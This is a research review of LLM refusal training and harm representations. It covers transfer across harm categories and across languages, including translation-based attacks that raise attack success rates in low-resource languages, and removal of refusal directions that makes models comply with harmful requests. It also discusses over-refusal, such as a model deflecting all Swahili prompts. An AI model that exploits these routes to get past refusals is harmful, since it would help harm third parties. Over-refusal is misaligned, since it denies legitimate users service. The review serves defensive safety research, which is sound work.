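Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, found evidence that the internal representation of harm is only partly shared across categories. If so, training on one category should give some protection against the others, but not full protection.

The study covers three chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and 11 categories of harm. Each category has 100 pairs of prompts that match in topic and wording but differ in intent. In one pair, both prompts ask for a plan for a hidden indoor growing operation, but the harmful one is for illegal cannabis and the harmless one is for heirloom tomatoes. The category vector $v_c$ is the difference between the two prompts' hidden states at the last instruction token, averaged over the category's pairs. A similar set of pairs drawn from all the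 categories gives a general harm vector, whose direction is $\hat v_g$.

They then removed from each category vector the part that lies along the general direction:

$$\tilde v_c=v_c-(v_c\cdot\hat v_g)\,\hat v_g$$

The remainder, $\tilde v_c$, is the category residual. As an example, if hidden states had only three numbers and the first measured general harm, a fraud vector of (4, 3, 0) and a harassment vector of (4, 0, 3) would have residuals of (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The cosine similarity of the residuals is 0, but that of the full vectors is 16/25, or 0.64, because they share the first number.

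A residual might capture only a category's topic and not its harmfulness. To check, Park and colleagues added residuals to the hidden states of harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence increased "Certainly" answers the most in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and the other five had little or none. The categories ranked similarly across models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

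Some residuals also made the models refuse harmless instructions, but this varied more from model to model, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.80. The residuals that most increased harm recognition did not always cause the most refusals. In Qwen, the hate and harassment residual raised the share of "Certainly" answers more than the illegal-activity residual did (60.6 versus 5.1 percentage points), but it caused refusals less often (1.0% versus 7.1% of the time).

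These results suggest that training on one category should transfer partially to others. Training can lower the loss by changing the model's response to the shared part, to the category's residual, or to both. In the example, training on fraud would protect fully against harassment if it acted only on the shared part, and not at all if it acted only on fraud's residual. Training that acted along the whole fraud vector would affect harassment at 64% strength. Related categories would transfer better if their residuals were also similar, which would fit Zou and colleagues' finding about closeness on Llama-3.

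The reasoning applies to losses on hidden states and on text. Representation rerouting moves the whole hidden state and has no term that favours the shared part, while text training depends on whatever its gradients strengthen. Lu and colleagues' bound, which ties the transfer of text training to the similarity of hidden states, is consistent with this reasoning.

Park and colleagues added each residual at a layer where it is orthogonal to the general harm direction. At later layers, most residuals still increased the hidden state's alignment with that direction, and did so more than random vectors. An unfamiliar category could therefore activate the general harm direction late in the model even if its early hidden states differ from those in the training data. The layer at which a hidden-state loss is applied may then affect how far the trained refusal transfers.

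Park and colleagues did not train any models to refuse, so partial transfer is an inference from their results. They also altered hidden states while models processed harmless instructions, and detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. Their results are better evidence that category-specific signals can affect a model than of how much those signals matter in ordinary harmful requests.

### A design that would compare the losses

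These experiments don't show whether training on hidden states or on text transfers better. Zou and colleagues trained chat models on hidden states and averaged results over strong attacks. Del Pinal and colleagues trained a helpful-only model on reasoned refusals and tested it with plain requests. Kasliwal and colleagues edited different chat models and measured refusals on another benchmark. The difference between a transfer share of 67% in one setting and 100% in another could come from the starting model, the examples or the test as easily as from the loss.

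A fair comparison would train every category with every loss on the same examples. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Chua and colleagues come closest with their matched comparison of SFT and HARC, but neither they nor Yousefpour and colleagues left any harm category out of training.

The crossed experiment could run as follows:

1. Choose six categories, remove examples that fit more than one, and keep the same number in each. Every example needs a harmful request, a refusal, a harmful answer and a harmless request on the same topic.
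2. Start from a model without refusal training, then repeat the experiment on an ordinary chat model.
3. For each loss, train one model per category and one on a mixture of all six, with the same total number of examples.
4. Tune each loss until the models refuse equally few harmless requests, using only data from the training category.
5. Test every model on all six categories, with and without attacks, and on the harmless requests for each category.

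The complete examples matter because the losses use different parts of them. SFT trains on the refusal and representation rerouting on the harmful answer, so comparing only those two would not separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the text. DPO uses both answers, which makes it a better match, but its labels need checking. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, an automated judge rated 82.2% of the preferred answers in one popular safety dataset as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in another as safe.

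If a method uses a harmfulness direction, the direction has to be computed from the training category alone. Chua and colleagues computed theirs from 300 prompts in AdvBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. If those prompts included examples from the held-out category, the direction would carry information about that category into training, even if every example of it had been removed from the main dataset.

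With two losses, the design requires training 14 models from each starting model, 12 on a single category each and two on the mixture. Training all 14 would take under five GPU-hours at the speed of Zou and colleagues' main training runs, and running the attacks would take additional GPU time.

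## Training in English, testing in other languages

Translating a harmful request changes its wording but keeps its meaning, so it tests which of the two refusal depends on. For circuit breakers, this is a harder test than an English jailbreak because the answer usually changes language too. Zou and colleagues' argument then holds only if producing a harmful answer in Thai involves much the same internal states as producing one in English.

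### Circuit breakers in six languages

Zou and colleagues translated HarmBench requests into six languages with Google Translate, and translated the replies back into English for judging. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) in percent. R2D2 is the model trained on text to withstand GCG.

| Language | Mistral, original | R2D2 | Mistral + RR | Llama-3, original | Llama-3 + RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
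| Mandarin | 50.7 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 24.8 | 3.3 |
| Italian | 50.7 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 26.6 | 3.7 |
| Ukrainian | 50.7 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 21.1 | 3.3 |
| Thai | 31.2 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Zulu | 6.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Guarani | 14.5 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 16.2 | 5.0 |
| **Average** | **34.1** | **4.7** | **7.3** | **19.3** | **3.5** |

Rerouting cut the average compliance rate by 82% on Llama-3 and 79% on Mistral, slightly less than the reductions over all ten tests. The original Llama-3 complied with 24.8% of requests in Mandarin, twice its 12.4% rate in plain English. The rerouted model complied with 3.3% of the Mandarin requests.

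R2D2 had a lower average than the rerouted Mistral and did better in four of the six languages, by the widest margin in Thai. Refusal can therefore transfer to other languages even when training uses no loss on hidden states. Part of R2D2's lead may come from refusing more often overall. On 500 harmless English requests from WildChat, R2D2 refused 10.6% and the rerouted Mistral 3.4%. Zou and colleagues did not repeat that check in the six languages. R2D2 also appears to come from a different chat model, with a starting point other than 34.1%.

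Zulu and Guarani, the two low-resource languages, provide little evidence for rerouting because the original models already scored low in them. When these two are excluded, rerouting lowers the average score from 23.7% to 3.3% on Llama-3 and from 45.8% to 9.0% on Mistral. This result is stronger, but it doesn't cover any low-resource language.

Earlier studies had found low-resource translations to be the more effective attacks, and Zou and colleagues did not explain the discrepancy. The models may have written Zulu too badly to give a harmful answer, since a garbled reply is still garbled after translation into English. Aziz and colleagues found that Llama-3.1, a later model, refused 92.7% of harmful requests in English but only 20.8% in Yoruba, so refusal is unlikely to be the main reason for a low ASR in such languages. But the original Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 16.2% of the Guarani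 requests, more than in plain English, so it could evidently write some Guarani. Zou and colleagues did not report how many replies were refusals and how many were nonsense, so the low-resource rows are weak evidence of transfer.

### English preference data alone

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, measured more directly how well training with a text loss transfers to other languages. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5 with DPO on 2,835 English preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, then tested them on 180 held-out requests in ten languages. The table gives the percentage of safe replies before and after DPO.

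| Language | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.6 → 98.9 | 93.9 → 97.8 | 93.3 → 99.4 |
| Bengali | 12.8 → 29.4 | 26.7 → 45.0 | 53.3 → 70.6 |
| Urdu | 7.2 → 38.3 | 18.3 → 33.3 | 33.9 → 50.6 |
| Pashto | 16.1 → 31.1 | 10.0 → 23.9 | 21.1 → 30.0 |
| Kurdish | 24.4 → 47.2 | 18.9 → 30.6 | 12.2 → 17.2 |
| Swahili | 17.2 → 40.6 | 6.7 → 17.8 | 6.1 → 7.2 |

English training helped in the five low-resource languages, but it helped larger models less. The average gain was 22 percentage points for the smallest model, 14 for the middle one and 10 for the largest. Bu and colleagues suggest that larger models keep languages in more separate parts of their hidden states. Three sizes of one model family are too few to establish that gains shrink with size, but the results show that a model can learn near-perfect refusal in English and almost none in Swahili.

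*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) disables refusal first, to limit the influence of the model developer's earlier refusal training, and then runs DPO on data in different mixtures of 12 European languages. Training on English data alone did not ensure safe replies in the other languages.

### Adding translated answers

The obvious remedy is to translate the training data. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) translated 100 English preference pairs into six languages and trained Llama-3.1-8B on all 700 pairs, including the English originals. They tested it on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests that native speakers translated from English. The figures are attack success rates (ASRs) in percent.

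| Training | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.6 | 20.3 | 52.4 | 16.8 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 31.9 |
| SFT | 12.7 | 9.8 | 31.4 | 8.6 | 31.8 | 39.4 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 6.4 | 3.2 | 15.9 | 2.5 | 22.9 | 37.1 | 14.7 |
| MPO | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 10.8 | 6.0 |

Every language in this test was also in the training data, so the results don't measure transfer to a new language. They show that 100 translated pairs may not be enough, because SFT and DPO training both included Swahili examples but barely changed the Swahili ASR. The paper attributes this to translation errors, which preference losses are sensitive to.

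MPO, the paper's own method, relies less on the translated pairs by taking its target from English. For each pair it computes a reward gap, which is how much more probable the model finds the safe answer than the harmful one, per token:

$$\text{RG}=\frac{1}{|y^{+}|}\log\pi(y^{+}\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y^{-}|}\log\pi(y^{-}\mid x)$$

In the original Llama-3.1 this gap averaged 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. MPO trains the gap in each other language, $\text{RG}^{t}_\theta$, to match the frozen model's English gap on the same pair:

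$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(\beta\,\text{RG}^{t}_{\theta}-\text{RG}^{\text{en}}_{0})^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big\|h_\theta(x^{\text{en}})-h_0(x^{\text{en}})\big\|_2^2$$

With $\beta=1$, a Swahili pair with those average gaps would add $(0.05-1.58)^2$, or about 2.3, to the first term. The second term holds the hidden states of English prompts in place. Removing it lowered the average ASR further, from 6.0% to 4.9%, but also lowered the average MT-Bench score from 5.25 to 4.86. So the loss on text produced the extra refusals, and the loss on hidden states protected the model's general ability.

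### Aligning the prompts' hidden states

Bu and colleagues translate only the prompts and keep the answers in English. Their consistency loss makes the hidden states of a prompt and its translations point in the same direction, so what the model learns from DPO on the English prompt should also apply to the translations.

For each request, they take the final layer's hidden state at the last prompt token in every language, pass it through a small linear map and rescale it to length one. The resulting vectors form the columns of a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1\geq\sigma_2\geq\dots\geq\sigma_m$, one for each of the $m$ languages. If all the vectors point the same way, only $\sigma_1$ is above zero. The loss rewards that concentration:

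$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(\sigma_j/\tau)}$$

If the vectors for two languages are at right angles, both singular values are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the cosine between the vectors is 0.6, the singular values are 1.26 and 0.63, and the loss is only 0.04 at $\tau=0.2$, a setting that Bu and colleagues recommend.

Adding this loss to English DPO raised the 7B Qwen's average rate of safe replies across the ten languages from 66.4% to 95.9%, and its rate in Swahili from 7.2% to 92.8%. DPO alone had left the hidden states of different languages about as far apart as before. This is good evidence that a loss on hidden states can add something English DPO lacks, although the model trained on prompts in all ten languages.

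Bu and colleagues also tested five languages not used in training: Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese. On MultiJail, Qwen's average ASR in these languages was 8.1% before training, 3.6% after DPO and 0.5% with the consistency loss. Gemma-2-9B's was 4.1% before training, 2.8% after DPO and 0.4% with the consistency loss. The consistency loss's additional gain over DPO therefore transferred, but these were easy languages. Before training, Qwen's ASR was at most 10.2% in any of them, compared with 30.8% in Swahili.

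The trained model often used English to answer prompts in low-resource languages. It answered one harmful question in Swahili by saying that there seemed to be a mix-up in the language and asking the user to rephrase. A model that gave this reply to every Swahili prompt would get a perfect safety score but be useless to Swahili speakers. Bu and colleagues did not test, in any language, whether the model refused harmless requests.

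Bu and colleagues also corrupted 30% of the translated training prompts with cuts and irrelevant text. Safe replies stayed at 96.6%, but accuracy on a multilingual multiple-choice test fell from 52.7% to 45.8%. They conclude that safety is a high-level property that survives noisy translation. The same worry applies here, because a model that had learned to refuse anything in an unfamiliar language would produce much the same result.

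### Languages left out of training

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of held-out languages. They trained every method on English, Chinese and Korean only, then tested them in ten languages, including Swahili and Bengali.

LASA first finds the layer where hidden states group most strongly by meaning rather than by language, which was layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. With the model frozen, it trains a small classifier on that layer to label prompts harmful or harmless. It then fine-tunes the model on ordinary text, with the classifier's score as an extra input. The classifier uses hidden states, but the loss that updates the model acts on text.

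The table compares each text loss with and without the classifier. KTO trains on single answers labelled good or bad, and ORPO adds a preference term to SFT. The figures are ASRs in percent, averaged over MultiJail and a translated HarmBench.

| Text loss | Llama-3.1, Swahili | Llama-3.1, Bengali | Qwen2.5, Swahili | Qwen2.5, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 52.0 | 52.0 | 71.0 | 39.5 |
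| DPO | 24.0 | 19.5 | 58.5 | 24.0 |
| SFT | 41.5 → 19.0 | 22.5 → 11.5 | 59.0 → 15.5 | 14.5 → 9.5 |
| KTO | 22.0 → 12.0 | 12.0 → 11.0 | 65.0 → 19.0 | 19.5 → 10.5 |
| ORPO | 25.5 → 18.5 | 14.0 → 6.5 | 50.5 → 28.5 | 13.0 → 5.5 |

Text losses transferred to languages absent from the training data. On Llama-3.1, DPO and KTO more than halved the attack success rate (ASR) in both languages, but on Qwen in Swahili, no text loss alone brought it below 50%. Adding the classifier lowered the ASR in all twelve pairings, most of all for Qwen in Swahili. MPO lost its advantage when the training data contained no Swahili. Its ASR in Swahili was then 29.5% on Llama-3.1 and 59.0% on Qwen, no better than DPO's.

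With the classifier at layer 14, Llama-3.1's average ASR over the ten languages was 2.8%, compared with 4.4% for KTO alone. Moving the classifier to the final layer, where hidden states group by language again, raised the average to 8.0%. Bu and colleagues, however, got their highest safety scores from the last layers. The two results are compatible because Bu and colleagues' loss forces the languages' hidden states together at whichever layer it is applied, while LASA needs a layer where they are already together.

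LASA can only use what the model understands of a prompt. Across the Qwen2.5 models, the classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's score on a Swahili version of MMLU, then levelled off. Models do seem to represent harmfulness in many low-resource languages, since Aziz and colleagues could still detect it in the hidden states of prompts that the models failed to refuse.

### Requirements for a fair test

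A fair test needs languages that the model can answer in. Aziz and colleagues measured 26.9% for Qwen2.5-7B on a Swahili version of MMLU, where guessing among four options would give 25%. But a low score on a knowledge test doesn't prove that a model can't follow the language. Gemma-2-9B scored only 28.9% on the same test, yet it refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili requests and 1.0% of harmless ones. A more direct check would be whether the model answers ordinary requests sensibly and in the user's language.

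Testing in other languages also needs a judge that someone has checked in each language. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B's ASR on MultiJail in Swahili is 30.8% in Bu and colleagues' results and 56.0% in Yang and colleagues', although both used GPT-4o as the judge. Bu and colleagues' MPO-trained Qwen gave safe replies to only 4.4% of the Swahili requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, but its Swahili ASR on MultiJail was 0.3%. The requests differ, but a difference between the judges more likely explains the gap. The MultiJail judge could label a reply "invalid", meaning irrelevant or not a natural sentence, while the other judge could only give a safety score. Zhao, Hu and colleagues instead counted irrelevant replies on MultiJail as successful attacks.

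Reporting refusals, harmful answers and invalid replies separately would remove most of this confusion. Aziz and colleagues also had people use machine translations to check 100 of their judge's decisions in each of six low-resource languages. The checkers agreed with the judge on 92.5% of decisions overall, and on 88% to 97% depending on the language. The judge misclassified answers as refusals more often than refusals as answers, which would make a model look safer than it is.

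Testing harmless requests in the same languages is just as necessary. Aziz and colleagues' refusal rates for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B show why. The rates are percentages, and the difference is in percentage points.

| Language | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 | 0.4 | 89.1 |
| Sinhala | 41.4 | 11.6 | 29.8 |
| Swahili | 22.9 | 9.0 | 13.9 |
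| Yoruba | 43.5 | 39.8 | 3.7 |
| Amharic | 4.4 | 5.4 | −1.0 |

Qwen refused harmful and harmless Yoruba requests almost equally often, although Yoruba looks like the safest of the study's six low-resource languages when only harmful requests are counted. The main results for MPO, the consistency loss and LASA don't compare refusals of harmful and harmless requests. All three papers report tests of general ability, but such tests barely showed the damage to Wertheizer and colleagues' retrained circuit breakers.

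The test requests are usually translated from English, so they leave out harms that speakers of other languages would express differently or that matter only in one place. For this reason, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) calls for tests with culturally grounded requests. Back-translation can catch translation errors, but it can't add the missing requests.

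## Whether low-resource prompts still register as harmful inside the model

When a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Swahili, its hidden states may contain no sign that the Swahili version is harmful, or they may contain a sign that fails to produce a refusal. The difference matters because hidden-state training in English can transfer to Swahili only through states that the two languages share. Aziz and colleagues found a usable harm signal in most low-resource prompts, while *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports that almost none of the English signal carries over. Both start from a 2025 study of refusal directions.

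### Refusal directions shared across languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages to make the PolyRefuse dataset. From these prompts they computed refusal directions with the same difference of means used for a harmfulness direction, but they chose the layer and token where removing the direction most reduced refusal. Removing the English direction made models comply with harmful requests in the other languages too. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in most languages. Directions from different languages were roughly parallel.

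Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, the dataset's only clearly low-resource language, before any intervention, compared with 1.9% in English. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma-2-9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues attributed failures outside English to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. On Llama-3.1, English scored 0.50 and German 0.22. Yoruba scored higher than German, at 0.32, even though the model refused far less in Yoruba. The score uses every dimension of the hidden state, so it also reflects differences in topic and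 wording. Two groups can therefore overlap by this measure and still separate well along a single direction.

### The harm signal in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. High-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the archive, while the six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1%. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused.

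| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| **Average** | **87.9** | **78.9** | **43.9** |

The models refused about 10% of harmless prompts in low-resource languages. The judge counted garbled and irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so some of the fall in refusals may come from models writing the language badly rather than giving harmful help.

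For each model, the researchers pooled the ten high-resource languages to compute one harmfulness direction, at the middle layer where removing it most reduced refusal. Removal cut refusal of harmful high-resource prompts to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the direction does influence refusal. They then projected prompts in every language onto this direction and calculated the AUC, or area under the curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

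$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_H n_N}\sum_{i=1}^{n_H}\sum_{j=1}^{n_N}\mathbf{1}\big[s(x_i^{\text{harmful}})>s(x_j^{\text{harmless}})\big]$$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages. Several model-language pairs had a high AUC but a low refusal rate, meaning the model answered many harmful prompts even though its hidden states distinguished most of them from harmless ones.

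Harmful prompts nonetheless scored lower in low-resource languages, so a fixed threshold can miss them. An invented example shows how the AUC can stay high despite such a shift:

| Language | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | AUC | Harmful prompts above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 2 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Low-resource | 1.2, 2.0, 2.8 | −0.8, 0.2, 1.4 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 1 of 3 |

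The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but which prompts a threshold flags depends on the score values. In the low-resource language, lowering the threshold from 2.5 to 1.5 would catch two of the three harmful prompts without flagging a harmless one.

Aziz and colleagues tested whether the low scores affect refusal by adding the direction to hidden states in increasing amounts. Refusal of harmful prompts in low-resource languages rose, but it peaked at a larger addition than in high-resource languages, which is consistent with the shift in scores.

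The score may not measure harm alone. Aziz and colleagues chose the layer by its effect on refusal and took the score at the final token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states group by whether the model is about to refuse. A low score could therefore reflect a weaker tendency to refuse, a weaker representation of harm, or both. Measuring the score at the end of the instruction instead would help separate the two.

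### Recalibrating the threshold at inference time

Aziz and colleagues used the harm signal to restore refusals through activation steering, without training the model:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, and describe every prompt by its coordinates in the ten-dimensional space that these directions span.
2. Fit a logistic classifier to those coordinates, using high-resource prompts plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. Choose the threshold $\tau$ on the same data.
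3. When a new prompt arrives, add the pooled harmfulness direction if the classifier's score $g(x)$ is above the threshold, and remove that direction if it is not.

$$h\leftarrow\begin{cases}h+\lambda v & \text{if } g(x)>\tau\\ h-(v^\top h)\,v & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The amount added, $\lambda$, is the gap between the upper quartile of harmful scores and the lower quartile of harmless scores in the high-resource languages. It is large enough to move many low-resource prompts into the range where the model would refuse in a high-resource language.

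The researchers measured selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. Across the six low-resource languages and three models, selectivity averaged 34.0 percentage points for the unmodified models and 54.5 with the researchers' method. With the same data, CAST, which adds a refusal vector when a prompt resembles a stored condition, averaged 33.6. AdaSteer, which adjusts steering strength to each prompt, averaged 6.8 because it refused 52.8% of harmless prompts.

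The next table gives selectivity for each model, averaged over the six languages.

| Model | Unmodified | Classifier from high-resource data | With 32 target-language examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

The evidence that calibration helps is clearest for Llama. A classifier with no examples from the target language made Llama less selective, and adding 64 examples more than doubled selectivity from that lower level. For Qwen and Gemma, the high-resource data alone produced most of the gain.

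Calibration can't fix every failure. In 67.8% of Qwen's remaining failures, compared with 50.3% of Llama's and 6.3% of Gemma's, the classifier had correctly flagged the prompt and the method had added the direction, but the model still didn't refuse. Qwen's classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful Amharic prompts, but the model didn't refuse most of those it flagged, which made up more than half of all harmful Amharic prompts. Some of those replies may have been garbled, since native speakers who examined Qwen's Amharic for *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found the script severely corrupted.

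### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

A high AUC is easier to reach when the harmless prompts look nothing like the harmful ones. PolyRefuse takes its harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and many of its harmful ones from AdvBench, so a classifier can partly separate them by topic and style. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) found that even prompt length separated samples from AdvBench and Alpaca with an AUC of 0.69.

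They trained linear probes on English hidden states and tested them in nine other languages. The easy test used prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca, and the hard test used XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. For each test, they chose the layer that worked best in English. The table gives AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse, a multilingual model.

| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
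|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

Poor translation doesn't easily explain the drop in AUC. Translating the prompts back into English showed nearly the same translation quality for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, but Qwen's AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Splitting words into many tokens may contribute. Qwen used about eight Telugu tokens for each English word, but it also used slightly more tokens in Hindi than in Amharic and lost far less accuracy in Hindi. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of tokenization from that of scarce training text.

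XSTest may exaggerate the loss. Many of its harmless prompts rely on English double meanings, such as "killing" a computer process. A literal translation might describe real killing, and the quality check would not detect this because translating it back would restore the English wording. The harmful prompts also differ between the two tests.

Even so, the results limit what Aziz and colleagues' AUCs can show. In Swahili and Telugu, a harmful prompt still outscored a harmless look-alike nearly 80% of the time, so some information about harm seems to be present. In Amharic, the probe did little better than guessing on either model, so much of the apparent harm signal there may have come from topic and style.

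### African languages and culturally adapted prompts

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* tests Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then wrote a second version of each with wording and contexts more natural to local speakers. Comparing the two versions can show whether the harm signal weakens because of the language or the cultural setting.

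For each language $\ell$, the study subtracts the mean hidden state of safe prompts from that of harmful prompts to get a vector $r_\ell$. It then calculates how much of the English vector $r_{\text{en}}$ is present in it:

$$\text{retained component}=\frac{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_{\text{en}}}\times 100$$

Each cell gives two percentages at layer 16, the first for literal translations and the second for culturally adapted prompts. A value of 100 means the harmful and safe averages are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. A negative value means harmful prompts score lower than safe ones on average.

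| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Hausa | −0.6 / −2.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 / −7.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |
| Twi | 3.7 / 2.4 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 8.6 / 6.6 |

Only Swahili prompts on Llama kept more than a tenth of the English signal. Culturally adapting the prompts changed the results by at most about three percentage points, so most of the loss had already occurred in the literal translations.

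The main weakness is the choice of safe prompts. The English ones came from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a translation corpus, and those in the other languages from general instruction datasets. The difference between harmful and safe text could therefore reflect topic and format, which vary by language. Subtracting the same safe average from both literal and adapted prompts also inflates the similarity between them, which the paper reports as 0.95 to 0.996.

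Aziz and colleagues tested their classifiers on IndoSafety, a benchmark of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited. The classifiers missed only about 5% of the harmful prompts overall, and 2.4% to 3.3% of those about sensitive regional issues. Cultural content alone therefore doesn't prevent a classifier from detecting harm, at least in these languages. But the harmless prompts were again ordinary instructions, so the experiment didn't test whether the classifiers can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them.

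In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) measured refusal drift, defined as one minus the cosine similarity between the average hidden states of harmful prompts in English and in another language. At layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, drift was 0.95 for Yoruba and Swahili, 0.60 for Hausa, 0.55 for Igala and 0.41 for Igbo. But the calculation doesn't subtract the hidden states of harmless prompts, so drift includes general differences between the languages as well as any difference in how the model represents harm. Drift also predicts refusal poorly. Arabic's drift of 0.90 was close to Yoruba's 0.95, but the model refused 90% of harmful requests in Arabic and 14% in Yoruba.

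Faruna also added an English direction while the models ran. On Mistral-7B, this raised refusal of harmful Igala prompts by 75 percentage points, and the model refused 6% of harmless prompts. On Llama-3-8B, it made the model refuse nearly every harmless prompt. Many of the refusals from the smaller models only expressed uncertainty about the language, so the gains overstate how much safety behaviour returned. Faruna reports that the method failed in Arabic, but those results are inconsistent and need replication before they can support conclusions. One entry adds a 21-point gain to a 90% starting rate, which would put refusal above 100%.

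### Whether the studies conflict

Aziz and colleagues and *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* both tested Swahili and Amharic on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Some of their disagreement comes from the measures. The retained component compares the gap between harmful and safe averages with the gap in English, while the AUC depends on how large the gap is relative to the spread of scores. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, then

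$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the gap in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the English gap is six standard deviations. A language that keeps 27% of it, like Swahili on Llama, has a gap of 1.6 and an AUC of about 0.87. Losing most of the English signal can therefore leave enough to separate the groups.

This can't reconcile the Amharic results. Literal Amharic prompts had negative retained components on both models, which would put the AUC below 0.5 under the same assumption, but Aziz and colleagues found AUCs far above 0.5 for every model and language. The choice of layer doesn't explain the disagreement for Qwen either, because one study used layer 15 and the other layer 16. The remaining differences include the prompts and the direction, which one study computed from English and the other from ten languages.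 The mismatched safe prompts are the most likely cause, which could be tested with little work by applying both measures to the same prompts.

The English refusal direction can also reduce compliance in a language whose own refusal direction is very different. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. At layer 30, the Bashkir refusal direction was almost at right angles to the English one. Yet adding the English direction cut compliance with harmful Bashkir requests from 88% to 41%, and with Tajik ones from 92% to 43%.

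The reverse didn't hold. Removing the Bashkir direction only raised compliance with harmful English requests from 4.9% to 5.9%. The model answers most harmful Bashkir prompts, so their average hidden state may contain too weak a refusal signal to yield a useful direction. Bashkir's similarity to English was higher at layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's at layers 20 to 25, so a study of only one layer could miss a signal that appears at another.

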